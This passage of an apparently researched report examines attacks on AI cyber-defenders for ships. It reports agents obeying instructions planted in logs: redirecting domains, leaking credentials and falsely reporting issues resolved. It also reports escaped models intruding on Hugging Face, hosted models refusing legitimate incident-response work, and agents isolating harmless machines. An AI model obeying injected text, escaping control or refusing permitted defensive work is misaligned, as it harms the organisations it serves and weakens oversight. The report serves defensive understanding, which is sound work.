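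In preliminary trials, the team found random false readings less effective than chosen ones. Trained defenders already struggled in IPMSRL's hard setting, which contained only random faults. A defender that can handle a 3% chance of a false alert on every node may still fail when an attacker chooses which node raises the alert.

A ship's exposure to poisoning depends on where its defender is trained. Han and colleagues assumed a system that keeps training while it is in use, so its training data comes from the network under attack. If engineers train a policy ashore in a simulator and freeze it before installation, an attacker would have to reach the simulator or the data used to build it. False readings can still mislead the frozen policy when it makes decisions.

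### Misleading a defender with ordinary activity

An attacker who can rewrite a defender's readings at will is already very powerful. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley argued in *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) that this makes direct tampering an unrealistic threat, since encryption and similar measures can protect the traffic and logs the attacker would have to alter. They considered it more realistic for an intruder to act on the network in ways that produce accurate but misleading records.

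This objection weakens the 2018 and 2019 results but does not refute them. Encryption protects a reading on its way to the defender, but it does not help when the attacker controls the machine that produces the reading, since an infected console can send a false status over an encrypted connection. Older control equipment may not support encryption at all.

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) tested the indirect approach in FARLAND, a training environment developed by the US research organisation MITRE with the National Security Agency. The attacker was trying to steal a valuable file from a 10-node network. The defender received counts of events for each machine, such as file transfers, remote logins, web requests and failed connections, but no list of infected machines. It could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, where the attacker would steal a fake file.

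When the attacker followed known techniques, the best-trained defender learned to trap it in the decoy network and earned an average reward close to the maximum of 1. Mixing in actions that normal users also take let the attacker change the event counts without falsifying any logs. It then stole the real file most of the time, and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy.

The ordinary-looking actions may have caused this failure by teaching the defender false lessons, which would be poisoning. They may also have made the attack look so much like normal work that the defender could not tell the two apart from the available counts, in which case training on clean data would not have helped. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The first would call for better protection of the training process, and the second for better sensors.

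Molina-Markham and colleagues also outlined a more deliberate attack, which they left for future work. The attacker would first calculate which observations would mislead the defender most, then choose the actions most likely to produce them. It could also make legitimate programs fail on a machine it controlled, so that ordinary users' failures would add to the misleading observations.

An intruder who is already on a ship's network when its anomaly detector starts learning can poison the detector with even less effort. In the tanker campaign, attacks on some ships went unnoticed. If the owner of one of those ships responded to the news by installing a defender that spent its first two weeks recording normal traffic, it might record the intruder's connections as normal too. Checking the network for existing intrusions before the learning period would reduce this risk, though on a ship that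 may mean waiting for specialists to come aboard.

### Cross-checking independent inputs

A defender can guard against false data from one source by comparing it with data from another. The best maritime evidence for this comes from ship perception rather than network defence. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) combined cameras, radar and AIS in a system that identifies objects around a vessel, and tested it partly in sea trials. If an attacker deceives only the camera, its data will conflict with the radar data. The combined system reduced the effect of several kinds of attack and eliminated it in some cases.

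However, Walter and colleagues found that combining inputs alone did not protect a basic version of the system from a coordinated attack. An attacker could send false AIS messages reporting a ship at the position of a small real object, such as a buoy. The camera and radar both detected the object, so all the inputs appeared to agree on a ship that did not exist. The team had to add further defensive checks.

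On a ship's control network, two alerts from the same console count as one source, because an attacker who controls the console controls both. A console's report that a cooling pump is running and a separate temperature reading from the engine are better evidence, if they do not pass through the same compromised controller. Comparing them could reveal that someone has manipulated the machinery. It would be less useful against a stolen password, which may leave no physical trace until the intruder uses it.

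### Instructions hidden in logs

Prompt injection works on a language-model defender because log entries and the operators' instructions reach the model as one sequence of text, in which nothing reliably separates the evidence from the instructions. The attacker needs no password or access to the network, because even a rejected request leaves a log entry containing the username or web address the attacker chose.

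Malware authors have already tried something similar. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima cited a malware sample, reported by the security company Check Point, that contained text telling any AI analyst to declare the malware harmless. The sample's existence doesn't show that the text worked.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text works. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, to classify log entries as benign or malicious, summarise them, and recommend responses. They tested each combination of these three tasks with four styles of attack and four levels of defence, making 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious and containing injected text. The model could not carry out any action.

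The styles of attack produced very different results:

- **Plain orders** to disregard earlier instructions never changed a classification and rarely affected the other jobs.
- **False authority**, in which the text claimed to come from someone responsible for security, made the undefended model classify 68% of malicious entries as benign.
- **Imitation of the log's structure**, which made the entry seem to end and a verdict seem to follow, corrupted 96% of undefended summaries.
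- **Text made to look encoded** failed every time.

The researchers tested four arrangements, the first with no defence. In the second, they labelled each field and told the model that the fields contained untrusted data. The third also filtered out suspicious phrases, and the fourth combined the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers. The table gives the average success rate across all attacks and jobs, followed by the rate of the most successful attack on each job.

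| Defence | Average | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and filtering | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because half of the tests used plain orders or encoded-looking text. These seldom worked, and a competent attacker would choose something else. Under the defence with the lowest average attack success rate, the best attack still succeeded in 20–38% of cases, depending on the job. That defence also protected classification less well than labels alone, by 16 percentage points, which is probably too large a gap to be chance. Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but they come too late to stop the false text from influencing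 its judgement. The study did not test filtering and fixed answers together.

Models were most vulnerable when writing summaries, because a summary can mislead without stating anything false. In the condition where 96% of attacks succeeded, no summary explicitly called the event benign. Instead, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that searched for explicit "benign" verdicts would have missed almost all of them. This is a problem for ships, where plain-language explanations are one of the main reasons to use a language model.

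Each test concerned a single entry, but a real intrusion usually leaves several. This makes a whole intrusion harder to hide than a single entry, and it gives the attacker more chances to provoke a harmful response. If an intrusion leaves five entries that the defender judges independently, an attacker with a 68% chance of suppressing each one hides them all only about 15% of the time ($0.68^5$). An attacker with a 10% chance of provoking a harmful response with each entry provokes at least one about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Real entries are not independent, because similar text will tend to succeed or fail together. If the defender summarises a whole batch at once, one well-placed entry may be enough to hide the rest.

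### How the question changes the result

Nakajima studied an agent that uses the forensic tool Velociraptor to investigate computers after a suspected intrusion. The attacker had already compromised a Windows machine and left instructions in the details of a scheduled task, which the agent would collect as evidence. In one demonstration, the agent reported no threat. In another, it described a legitimate software-update task as malicious and invented reasons. On a ship, the first result would leave the intruder in place, and the second could lead the crew to disable something they need.

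He then tested the hiding attack on four models, using four versions of the analyst's request and running 50 trials of each combination. The most formal request set out the steps of the investigation and required the answer in a fixed format. With that request, the attack failed every time against three models and succeeded in 12% of trials against the fourth, gpt-oss-120B. With the three looser requests, it succeeded in 98–100% of trials against Qwen3-235B and in 0–34% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

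Nakajima recommends a fixed answer format as part of a layered defence, but Pandey and Bhujang found that a third of false-authority attacks still succeeded when answers were fixed. The experiments used different models and attacks. Nakajima's formal request also differed from the casual one in its length, detailed steps and stated objective as well as its format, and any of these could have helped. The safer conclusion is that the wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. An engineer responding to an alarm is likely to type a short, casual question, which was usually the more dangerous way to ask in these tests.

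### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Injected text may lead directly to an action when the model can run commands, whereas a person reading a misleading summary can still question it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested this with eight models acting as assistants that diagnose faults in cloud systems. He placed 32 attack texts in realistic logs and error reports on Amazon's cloud platform, along with 10 harmless texts for comparison, and ran each five times. The test software intercepted every command before it could take effect.

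In one condition, the models could run commands to investigate and fix problems. In another, Shah told them to report their findings but not fix anything. The first two columns below show how often a model issued the attacker's exact command. The last two show how often a model that was free to act issued any command the test classified as dangerous.

| Model | Attacker's command, free to act | Attacker's command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, attack texts | Any dangerous command, harmless texts |
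|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

A model can recognise an attack and still act unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injected text in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the attacker's command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31. It issued none on the harmless texts, so the attack texts probably had some influence. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the injected text in 128 trials, yet it issued the attacker's exact command in 8.8% of all its trials. It also issued dangerous commands in 18% of the trials with harmless texts. In one case, Gemini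 2.5 Pro noticed that a command was suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

The texts that worked best looked like routine maintenance advice. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five trials but followed one disguised as a standard operating procedure in all five. This is hard to defend against because logs and error reports often contain genuine repair advice, and a model needs to follow some of it to be useful for fixing faults.

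Filters designed to catch prompt injection did poorly. Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each detected one of the 32 attack texts, and Google's detected none. Amazon's did not inspect the data that tools returned to the model. According to Shah, the filters recognised the same texts when he removed the surrounding log format, so a maritime company that tested its filter on isolated examples could greatly overestimate how well it works.

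Telling the models not to fix anything was much more effective for seven of the eight, but it removes the main reason for having autonomous response. The instruction is also just more text in the model's input, which the model may not follow, as Llama's 30% rate shows. The figures are limited because Shah wrote the attack texts himself, judged commands with simple pattern matching that he had not validated, and gave the models broader powers than many commercial products allow.

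A case study by Nguyen comes closer to an autonomous defender. It used a working detection-and-response system in which a language model read logs and changed firewall rules without human approval. The attacker could do nothing except generate activity on a monitored machine. Without extra protection, log content triggered harmful firewall actions in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway. On a ship, the equivalent might be blocking the satellite router, which would cut off the team ashore during the incident.

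Nguyen's defence checks that every detail of a proposed action, such as the address to block, comes from a trusted field that ordinary software has extracted from the log, and never from the model's free-text reasoning. With the full defence, none of the eight scenarios led to a harmful action. This is encouraging, but a defence that failed against 30% of attacks would still pass eight independent tests about 6% of the time ($0.7^8$). A trusted field can also contain a false value. If an attacker forges a network packet's source address, the software may extract that address correctly and the defender may still block the wrong machine.

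### The GhostJacking demonstrations

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Tenet demonstrated attacks of this kind on widely used commercial platforms at the DEF CON hacking conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one that used Cloudflare, a service that filters web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded its text. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the blocked request, the agent followed the instructions in it, redirected the company's internet domain to an attacker's address and reported the problem as resolved.

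Tenet, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, said that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from another security vendor, PointGuard AI, describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests and notes no confirmed use against a real organisation.

The other demonstrations used Datadog and Sentry, which monitor software for faults. On Datadog, the attacker used a key that companies often leave exposed on their websites to plant a false alert. The agent that investigated the alert ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials. On Sentry, the platform's own AI read a false fault report and adopted the attacker's proposed repair as its conclusion. A programming agent then relied on that conclusion and ran the code. A second AI is therefore a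 poor check on the first if it sees the first one's findings but not the original evidence. A shipping company could create the same weakness by letting an agent on a ship summarise logs for an agent ashore.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported that Tenet had informed the three platforms in June. It also reported that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this goes beyond its figures, which show that 42% of the companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company is exposed to the attacks only if it also lets an AI agent read and act on the affected data.

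### Language-model defenders aboard ship

All of these language-model tests took place on land systems or in laboratories. A ship's machinery network would probably give attackers fewer places to insert text, because much of its data is numbers and fixed alarm codes. But the ship's firewall, email and office computers produce the same kinds of free text as any company's. A defender would need the logs from the ship's FortiGate devices to spot the kind of intrusion that NPR's official described, and those logs are also where an outsider can most easily leave text for it to read.

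Newer models have replaced many of those in the tests and may resist these attacks better, but guessing is risky because predictions based on older results can be too high or too low. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that plain orders would make an undefended model misclassify 92% of malicious entries, but the actual figure was zero. It also underestimated how well imitation of the log's structure would survive the defences. A model's age and size are not reliable guides either, since the models in Shah's tests ranged from 0% to 86% in the same month and Anthropic's larger model did worse than its smaller one.

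Old models may also stay in use longer at sea than in offices. A defender that must work when the satellite link fails needs a model on the ship's own hardware, and the owner may update it as rarely as the rest of the ship's software. Nakajima chose openly available models for much of his work because investigators can run them offline and keep sensitive data in-house, which a shipping company might also want. The looser requests left one of those models, Qwen3-235B, almost defenceless. An owner would need to repeat such tests with the ship's own logs, and again after any change to the model, its instructions or the commands it can run.

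## Taking over the defender's software, credentials and updates

An attacker who takes over an AI defender's software, the accounts it uses or the company that updates it can choose the defender's actions directly, rather than feeding it false data and hoping that it makes a useful mistake.

A defender is worth this effort to an attacker because of the information and permissions it needs to do its job. To detect intrusions, it needs a view of the whole network, so it holds a current list of the ship's machines and the connections between them, which an intruder might otherwise spend days assembling. To contain them, it needs permission to disconnect machines and disable accounts. Because it does this routinely, the crew and the security operations centre have little reason to question one more disconnection.

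An attacker can sometimes use the defender's authority without taking anything over. A **confused deputy** is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. On a ship, an intruder with a stolen login for an office computer can't disable the chief engineer's account, but may be able to trick the defender into disabling it.

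Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes how an attacker can manipulate AI agents that run computer networks, either through prompt injection or by corrupting the incident histories and repair guides they consult. Corrupting these sources biases an agent's diagnoses towards the conclusion the attacker wants. It leaves the agent's code and passwords intact, so an inspection of its software would find nothing wrong.

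### What each part gives an attacker

The entries in this table follow from how security products generally work. No published trial has tested these takeovers on a ship.

| Part of the defender | What the attacker gains | What the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (software or a device that watches a machine or network segment) | A blind spot, and often full control of the machine on which the sensor runs | Probably nothing, or a sensor missing from a status page |
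| Management console | A map of the network, and the power to silence alerts or order containment anywhere | Nothing if the attacker only silences alerts; several machines going offline together if the attacker orders containment |
| Service accounts (logins for programs rather than people) | The defender's permissions, which the attacker can use from another machine | Disabled logins or changed settings that the records attribute to the defender |
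| Model and rule updates | Control over what every installed copy detects and how it responds | Nothing, or the same fault on many machines at once |
| Tool connections (links through which an AI agent uses other software) | Copies of the data passing through, and a way to give the agent false results | Usually nothing, because the tool keeps working |
| Shore centre | Access to the defenders on every ship it serves | Plausible instructions from people the crew trusts, or silence |

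The crew would usually notice little until the attacker chose to cause harm. They would then probably call the team ashore, which would not help if the attacker controlled the shore centre.

So far, attackers have often found it easier to avoid a security sensor than to take it over. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, an American security company, describes ransomware groups that avoid computers with sensors and encrypt only the servers that host virtual machines. In one intrusion in mid-2025, a group that CrowdStrike calls Scattered Spider took three hours to copy the database holding a company's user accounts and password data, and touched only one monitored computer on the way. Intruders have more room to do this on a ship, because many controllers and old operator panels cannot run a sensor.

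The same intrusion shows how attackers with a stolen login can use a security product against its owner. The group persuaded a help desk to reset a password. It then used a second compromised account to open the company's privileged access management system, which protects administrators' passwords, and retrieved the one it needed. It did not have to exploit a flaw in the system.

Service accounts attract attackers for similar reasons. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that once the intruder could run code on the company's machines, it relied mainly on exposed service credentials. A defender's service account may have wider permissions than anyone aboard. It is also active at all hours, so the time of day doesn't reveal a thief's use of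 it.

### Compromised security products and AI tools

The attackers in the tanker campaign got in through a security product, if NPR's official was right that they exploited FortiGate devices. On land, CrowdStrike found that attackers it linked to China systematically exploited flaws in firewalls and remote-access devices in 2025 to gain long-term access. The firewall maker SonicWall said in October 2025 that an intruder had obtained the backed-up firewall settings of every customer that used its cloud backup service. These files describe the defences of the network behind each firewall and include encrypted passwords.

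Attackers have also compromised the connections that AI agents use. According to CrowdStrike, in the third quarter of 2025 someone published an imitation of a connector that lets agents send email through Postmark. The imitation forwarded users' emails to the attacker. A defender that sent its incident reports through such a connector would reveal its findings to the attacker. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of organisations, including the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. A defender's tool connections rely on the same sort of tokens, although neither Drift nor Postmark's connector was a defender.

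Direct attacks on AI security tools have been cruder. CrowdStrike describes a phishing email with hidden text meant to disrupt AI tools that sort suspicious messages, and says such techniques have not worked consistently at scale. The attacker was trying to deceive the tool rather than take control of it.

In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, to a public software library. The code was designed to use AI assistants already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code. In the press release for that report, CrowdStrike made the broader claim that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. That claim has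 been widely repeated, including by the government technology news site MeriTalk, and it makes hijacked AI tools seem more common than the report does.

The assistants used in the Nx attack were programmers' tools, not security agents, and the account of the attack does not give the number that complied. The attacker's code was also already running on the computer when it prompted the assistant. The method could still work against a defender, because malware on the same machine as a language-model agent might be able to send it requests, which the agent would carry out with permissions that the malware lacked.

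No public report describes an attacker taking over an AI defender on a ship. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such defenders are safe, because few ships are known to have one, owners rarely publish details of an intrusion, and a compromised defender would make an intrusion harder for the crew to discover.

### The Fanava attacks

In August 2025, a group called Lab Dookhtegan said it had cut the satellite links of dozens of Iranian ships by breaking into Fanava, the Tehran company that provided the links. According to Risky Bulletin's *Hackers sabotage Iranian ships at sea, again*, leaked files show that the group found the ships' satellite terminals in Fanava's database and then sent each one code that wiped its storage. The group therefore did not have to find a separate way into each ship.

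No AI defender was involved. The attackers disabled software called Falcon. The Maritime Executive's *Hackers Disable Iranian Merchant Shipping Communications* (2025) calls it a cybersecurity system, but Iran International's *Hackers disrupt communications of dozens of Iranian oil and cargo ships* (2025) describes it as the control software for the satellite connection. It is unrelated to CrowdStrike's security product of the same name. The attacks matter here because a company that manages defenders across a fleet has the same kind of access that Fanava had.

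Published counts of the ships differ, partly because there were two attacks. The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications* reports that in March 2025 the group claimed to have disconnected 116 ships, 50 belonging to the National Iranian Tanker Company (NITC) and 66 to the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL). In August it claimed 64 (39 tankers and 25 cargo ships), which Paganini (2025) rounds to 60 in *Lab Dookhtegan hacking group disrupts communications on dozens of Iranian ships*.

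CIR Magazine's *AI exposing maritime sector to greater cyber risk*, citing research by the security company Cydome, wrongly refers to "116 tankers". Of those ships, 66 belonged to IRISL, whose fleet is mainly container ships and bulk carriers, according to TradeWinds. Adding the two attacks together would also be a mistake, because the total would be 180 ships and the two companies have only 154 between them, according to fleet figures in TradeWinds. If both claims are true, the group must have disconnected at least 26 ships twice.

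All these counts come from the attackers. Neither shipping company acknowledged any effect on its operations, although Cydome judged the August claims credible. It is also unclear how the March attack worked. Cydome suggested at the time that the group might have found the terminals online and used factory-set passwords, while Risky Bulletin later wrote that both attacks worked the same way.

The group may have stayed inside Fanava for months. Paganini quotes Nariman Gharib, a blogger who examined the leaked files and estimated five months. The email logs Gharib cites go back only to May, so they directly support a little over three. Even three months would have given the attackers time to learn which ships depended on which terminals and to choose when to act. A shore centre for AI defenders would hold information more useful to attackers, including each ship's alerts and the weaknesses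 its owner had not yet fixed.

The crews would have noticed this attack, because email and other satellite services stopped. A satellite communications terminal carries messages and data, and a ship can navigate without it, so Paganini goes too far in saying that the ships also lost navigation. Paganini also reports that every ship needed a complete reinstallation of the system, and The Maritime Executive says that the modems had to be physically replaced. The group had also gained control of the internet telephone service between ship and shore. A crew that doubts an instruction from its security team would normally call back to check, and an attacker who controls the telephone service could interfere with the call.

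In 2023, an attack on DNV's fleet-management software, ShipManager, affected about 1,000 vessels, according to MarineLink. DNV said that the software aboard still worked offline. In October 2025, ransomware at Furuno, a Japanese maker of radar and electronic chart systems, interrupted updates and service. Cytur, the Korean security vendor, warns in Cyprus Mail's *Maritime cyberattacks doubled in 2025, report finds* (2026) that one compromised vendor or update server could spread malicious code across whole fleets. Nobody has reported this happening through ShipManager or Furuno.

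### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A security company can cause similar disruption by mistake. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon sensor, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

The update was a small file of detection settings, not a new version of the program. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new settings called for 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted area. In an ordinary program, this error might have crashed only that program. Falcon's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it could watch and block other software, and such an error there stops the whole machine. Because the sensor started with Windows, many machines crashed again whenever someone restarted them.

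CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix machines that had already crashed. On many of them, a technician had to start a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. At sea, an officer would have to do this by following instructions over the phone, and the company might keep the key ashore. A ship whose satellite link was down for those 78 minutes would have avoided the fault by chance.

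The effects reached ports within hours. The Baltic Hub container terminal in Gdańsk asked customers to stop sending containers, and some terminals in the United States opened late. The failures were in the computers that organise cargo. They show that a product installed to protect a terminal can stop it from working, even with no intruder on the network.

CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, widened its testing and begun releasing detection settings in stages. Customers can now choose when to receive these settings, whereas before the outage they could delay new versions of the sensor but not files of this kind. Microsoft has started moving security products out of the kernel and gave security companies an early version of the necessary software in July 2025. It has also introduced a way to repair some machines remotely when they fail to start. This requires a recent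 version of Windows and an internet connection, and a ship may lack both.

Releasing updates in stages works best against errors that appear immediately. Suppose a company manages 60 ships and sends each update to three of them a day before the rest. An update that crashes machines on arrival would affect three ships instead of 60. But an attacker who controlled the update could make it behave normally until it had reached all 60, so the company would see nothing wrong during the trial on three ships.

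Delaying every update is also risky. The tanker intruders reportedly used known flaws, and an owner who waits a month to see whether an update is safe leaves any flaw it fixes open for that month. A firewall facing the internet usually needs its fixes quickly, but a sensor on an engine-control computer can often wait until the ship is in port.

### When the defender stops working

An attacker may only need to make the defender unavailable. If the defender relies on a language model ashore, cutting the satellite link will do this. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move to another machine after first getting into a network. The figure comes from intrusions on land, but it suggests that even a short interruption helps an attacker who can choose when it begins.

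Access to a remote model can also end for reasons unrelated to the ship. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable and Mythos, to comply with US export controls. It restored them on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. A defender built on either model would have needed a replacement for nearly three weeks. The effect on the defender would be much the same as a long outage, though few owners would think of export controls when planning for a cyberattack.

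A hosted model may also refuse the work even when it is available. This happened during the July intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's staff first tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

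Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, citing a later Hugging Face report. According to that report, the models refused "a large part of that work", so the failure may have been less complete than the first account implied. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were not subject to the restrictions that stopped the defenders.

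The refusals affected the investigation, not the first detection. Hugging Face says an AI system sorting its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, but it does not name the model behind that system. The company has an interest in recommending openly available models because it hosts and promotes them. However, its account of the blocked requests is specific, and it did not argue against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model on their own machines before an incident.

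A shipping company could easily miss this weakness during testing, because routine alerts contain little that would trigger a refusal. A hosted model might work well for months and then refuse to analyze the logs of a serious attack. A realistic test would therefore include attack logs as well as harmless faults. Intruders might also learn to provoke refusals. Help Net Security describes an attack called retrieval jamming, which floods the documents an agent consults with material that makes it refuse, stalling the response to an incident.

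A ship's crew would not have the engineers and powerful computers that Hugging Face had ready when the hosted models failed. Installing a model aboard in advance would avoid provider refusals and the need for a satellite link. It would not remove the other risks, because someone would still have to update the model, and an intruder who took over its computer could switch it off.

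## When containment is mistaken or does more harm than the attack

A defender can do damage even when no attacker has deceived it or taken it over. It may cut off a healthy machine, an infected machine that the ship depends on at that moment, or far more of the network than necessary.

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington) gives examples from office networks. In one, an AI agent mistakes a Microsoft update server for a malicious one and blocks it, so no computer in the company receives its patches. In another, an agent finds an intruder communicating secretly through DNS (the service that turns names into network addresses) and blocks the DNS server. This stops the intruder but makes the network unusable for everyone.

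Badly timed containment matters more on a ship, where the crew may go all night without needing an engine controller and then need it urgently for twenty minutes.

These failures need different remedies. A more accurate detector will cut off fewer healthy machines, but it can't prevent a badly timed response to a correct alert. For that, the defender would also need to know where the ship is and what the crew is doing. When a defender cuts off too much, the network's wiring is often the cause. If one network switch serves both an infected console and an engine controller, a defender that can only disable the whole switch will cut off both. Engineers call the machines and functions that one action can affect that action's blast radius.

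### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare. For example, a hypothetical company monitors 10,000 machines across its fleet, and 1 in 1,000 is compromised on a given day. The detector catches 95% of compromised machines and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

Ten machines are compromised, and the detector flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags 99.9 of the 9,990 clean machines. The probability that a flagged machine is really compromised is therefore

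$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

Only about 8.7% of the alarms are true. A ship with 200 machines would have about two false alarms a day. If the defender contained every machine it flagged, it would cut off between ten and eleven healthy machines for each infected one.

Evidence from a second sensor can change this result. Suppose the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would confirm about 9 of the 9.5 true alarms but only about 1 of the 99.9 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms raised by both sensors would be true. However, requiring both sensors to agree would catch only about 90% of compromised machines ($0.95^2$), compared with 95% for one sensor.

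Sensors on a ship often make mistakes for the same reason. When an engineer connects a laptop to update an engine controller, a network sensor may flag the new connection while separate software flags the changed settings. Both are reacting to the same harmless job, even though the two products may come from different companies and share no data. The next table shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of the second sensor. In every row, that sensor still confirms 95% of the true alarms.

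| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Share of double alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

If the second sensor merely copies the first, the share stays at 8.7%.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common intrusions are. If investigators have confirmed an intruder aboard and believe that 1 machine in 20 is compromised, 83% of the original detector's alarms will be true. An owner could reasonably give a defender more freedom during a confirmed incident than on an ordinary day.

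At 8.7%, containment is worthwhile on average only if stopping a real intrusion prevents more than about 10.5 times as much harm as cutting off a healthy machine causes. Quarantining an email attachment easily meets that threshold. Disconnecting a propulsion controller might meet it in port but fall far short in a channel.

Owners can't yet look up a false alarm rate for ships, because the Coast Guard's accounts of its 2025 tests don't include one. They can measure their own by running a new defender for several weeks with permission only to raise alerts, then checking how many of the machines it would have cut off were healthy.

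### Language-model agents with containment tools

A language-model agent can make further mistakes after the alarm, when it chooses what to cut off. OpenSec (2026), a benchmark from a single-author preprint, measures those choices in simulated incidents on an office network.

In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen login details, moves to another machine, reaches company data and tries to steal it. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset user accounts or submit a report. Containment is scored by the commands the agent carries out, so only writing "I should isolate this machine" earns no credit.

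The author ran each model through 40 episodes. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, contained something in every episode. Its false positive rate, the share of episodes in which it took at least one containment action against something harmless, was 82.5%, or 33 of 40. The share of individual actions that were wrong was lower, with about 45 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones. GPT-5.2 typically stopped the real threat but also cut off something harmless. The preprint's first version gave different figures, so articles that cite that version may not match these.

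By 19 February 2026, the leaderboard also included newer models. In the table, "checked first" is the share of containment actions that the agent took after looking up trusted evidence about the target.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong actions per correct one | Checked first | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
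| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 0.42 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 0.21 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 0.44 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 0.69 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false positive rates in large part because they acted less often. Kimi K2.5 contained something in 21 episodes, and in 18 of those (86%) it contained something harmless, a slightly higher share than GPT-5.2's. The share for Sonnet 4.5 was 18 of 25 (72%). GPT-5.2 Codex had the lowest share, at 24 of 39 (62%).

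Looking for evidence first did not prevent mistakes either. Sonnet 4.6 checked most often and still contained something harmless in 37 of its 40 episodes. The author found that GPT-5.2 tended to mistakenly isolate the machine to which the attacker was expected to move next, and to block harmless domains with names suggesting billing or human resources. The author attributes this to the model relying more on general expectations about valuable targets than on the available evidence. An agent with the same habit on a ship might cut off the engine controls because they are an obvious target.

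The author also tried to train a small model to show restraint, using the benchmark's score as the reward. The trained model took a containment action in 75% of episodes and acted against something harmless in 70%. The score capped the penalty for wrong actions, so a model could incur the full penalty and still earn points for correct ones.

These results come with several cautions:

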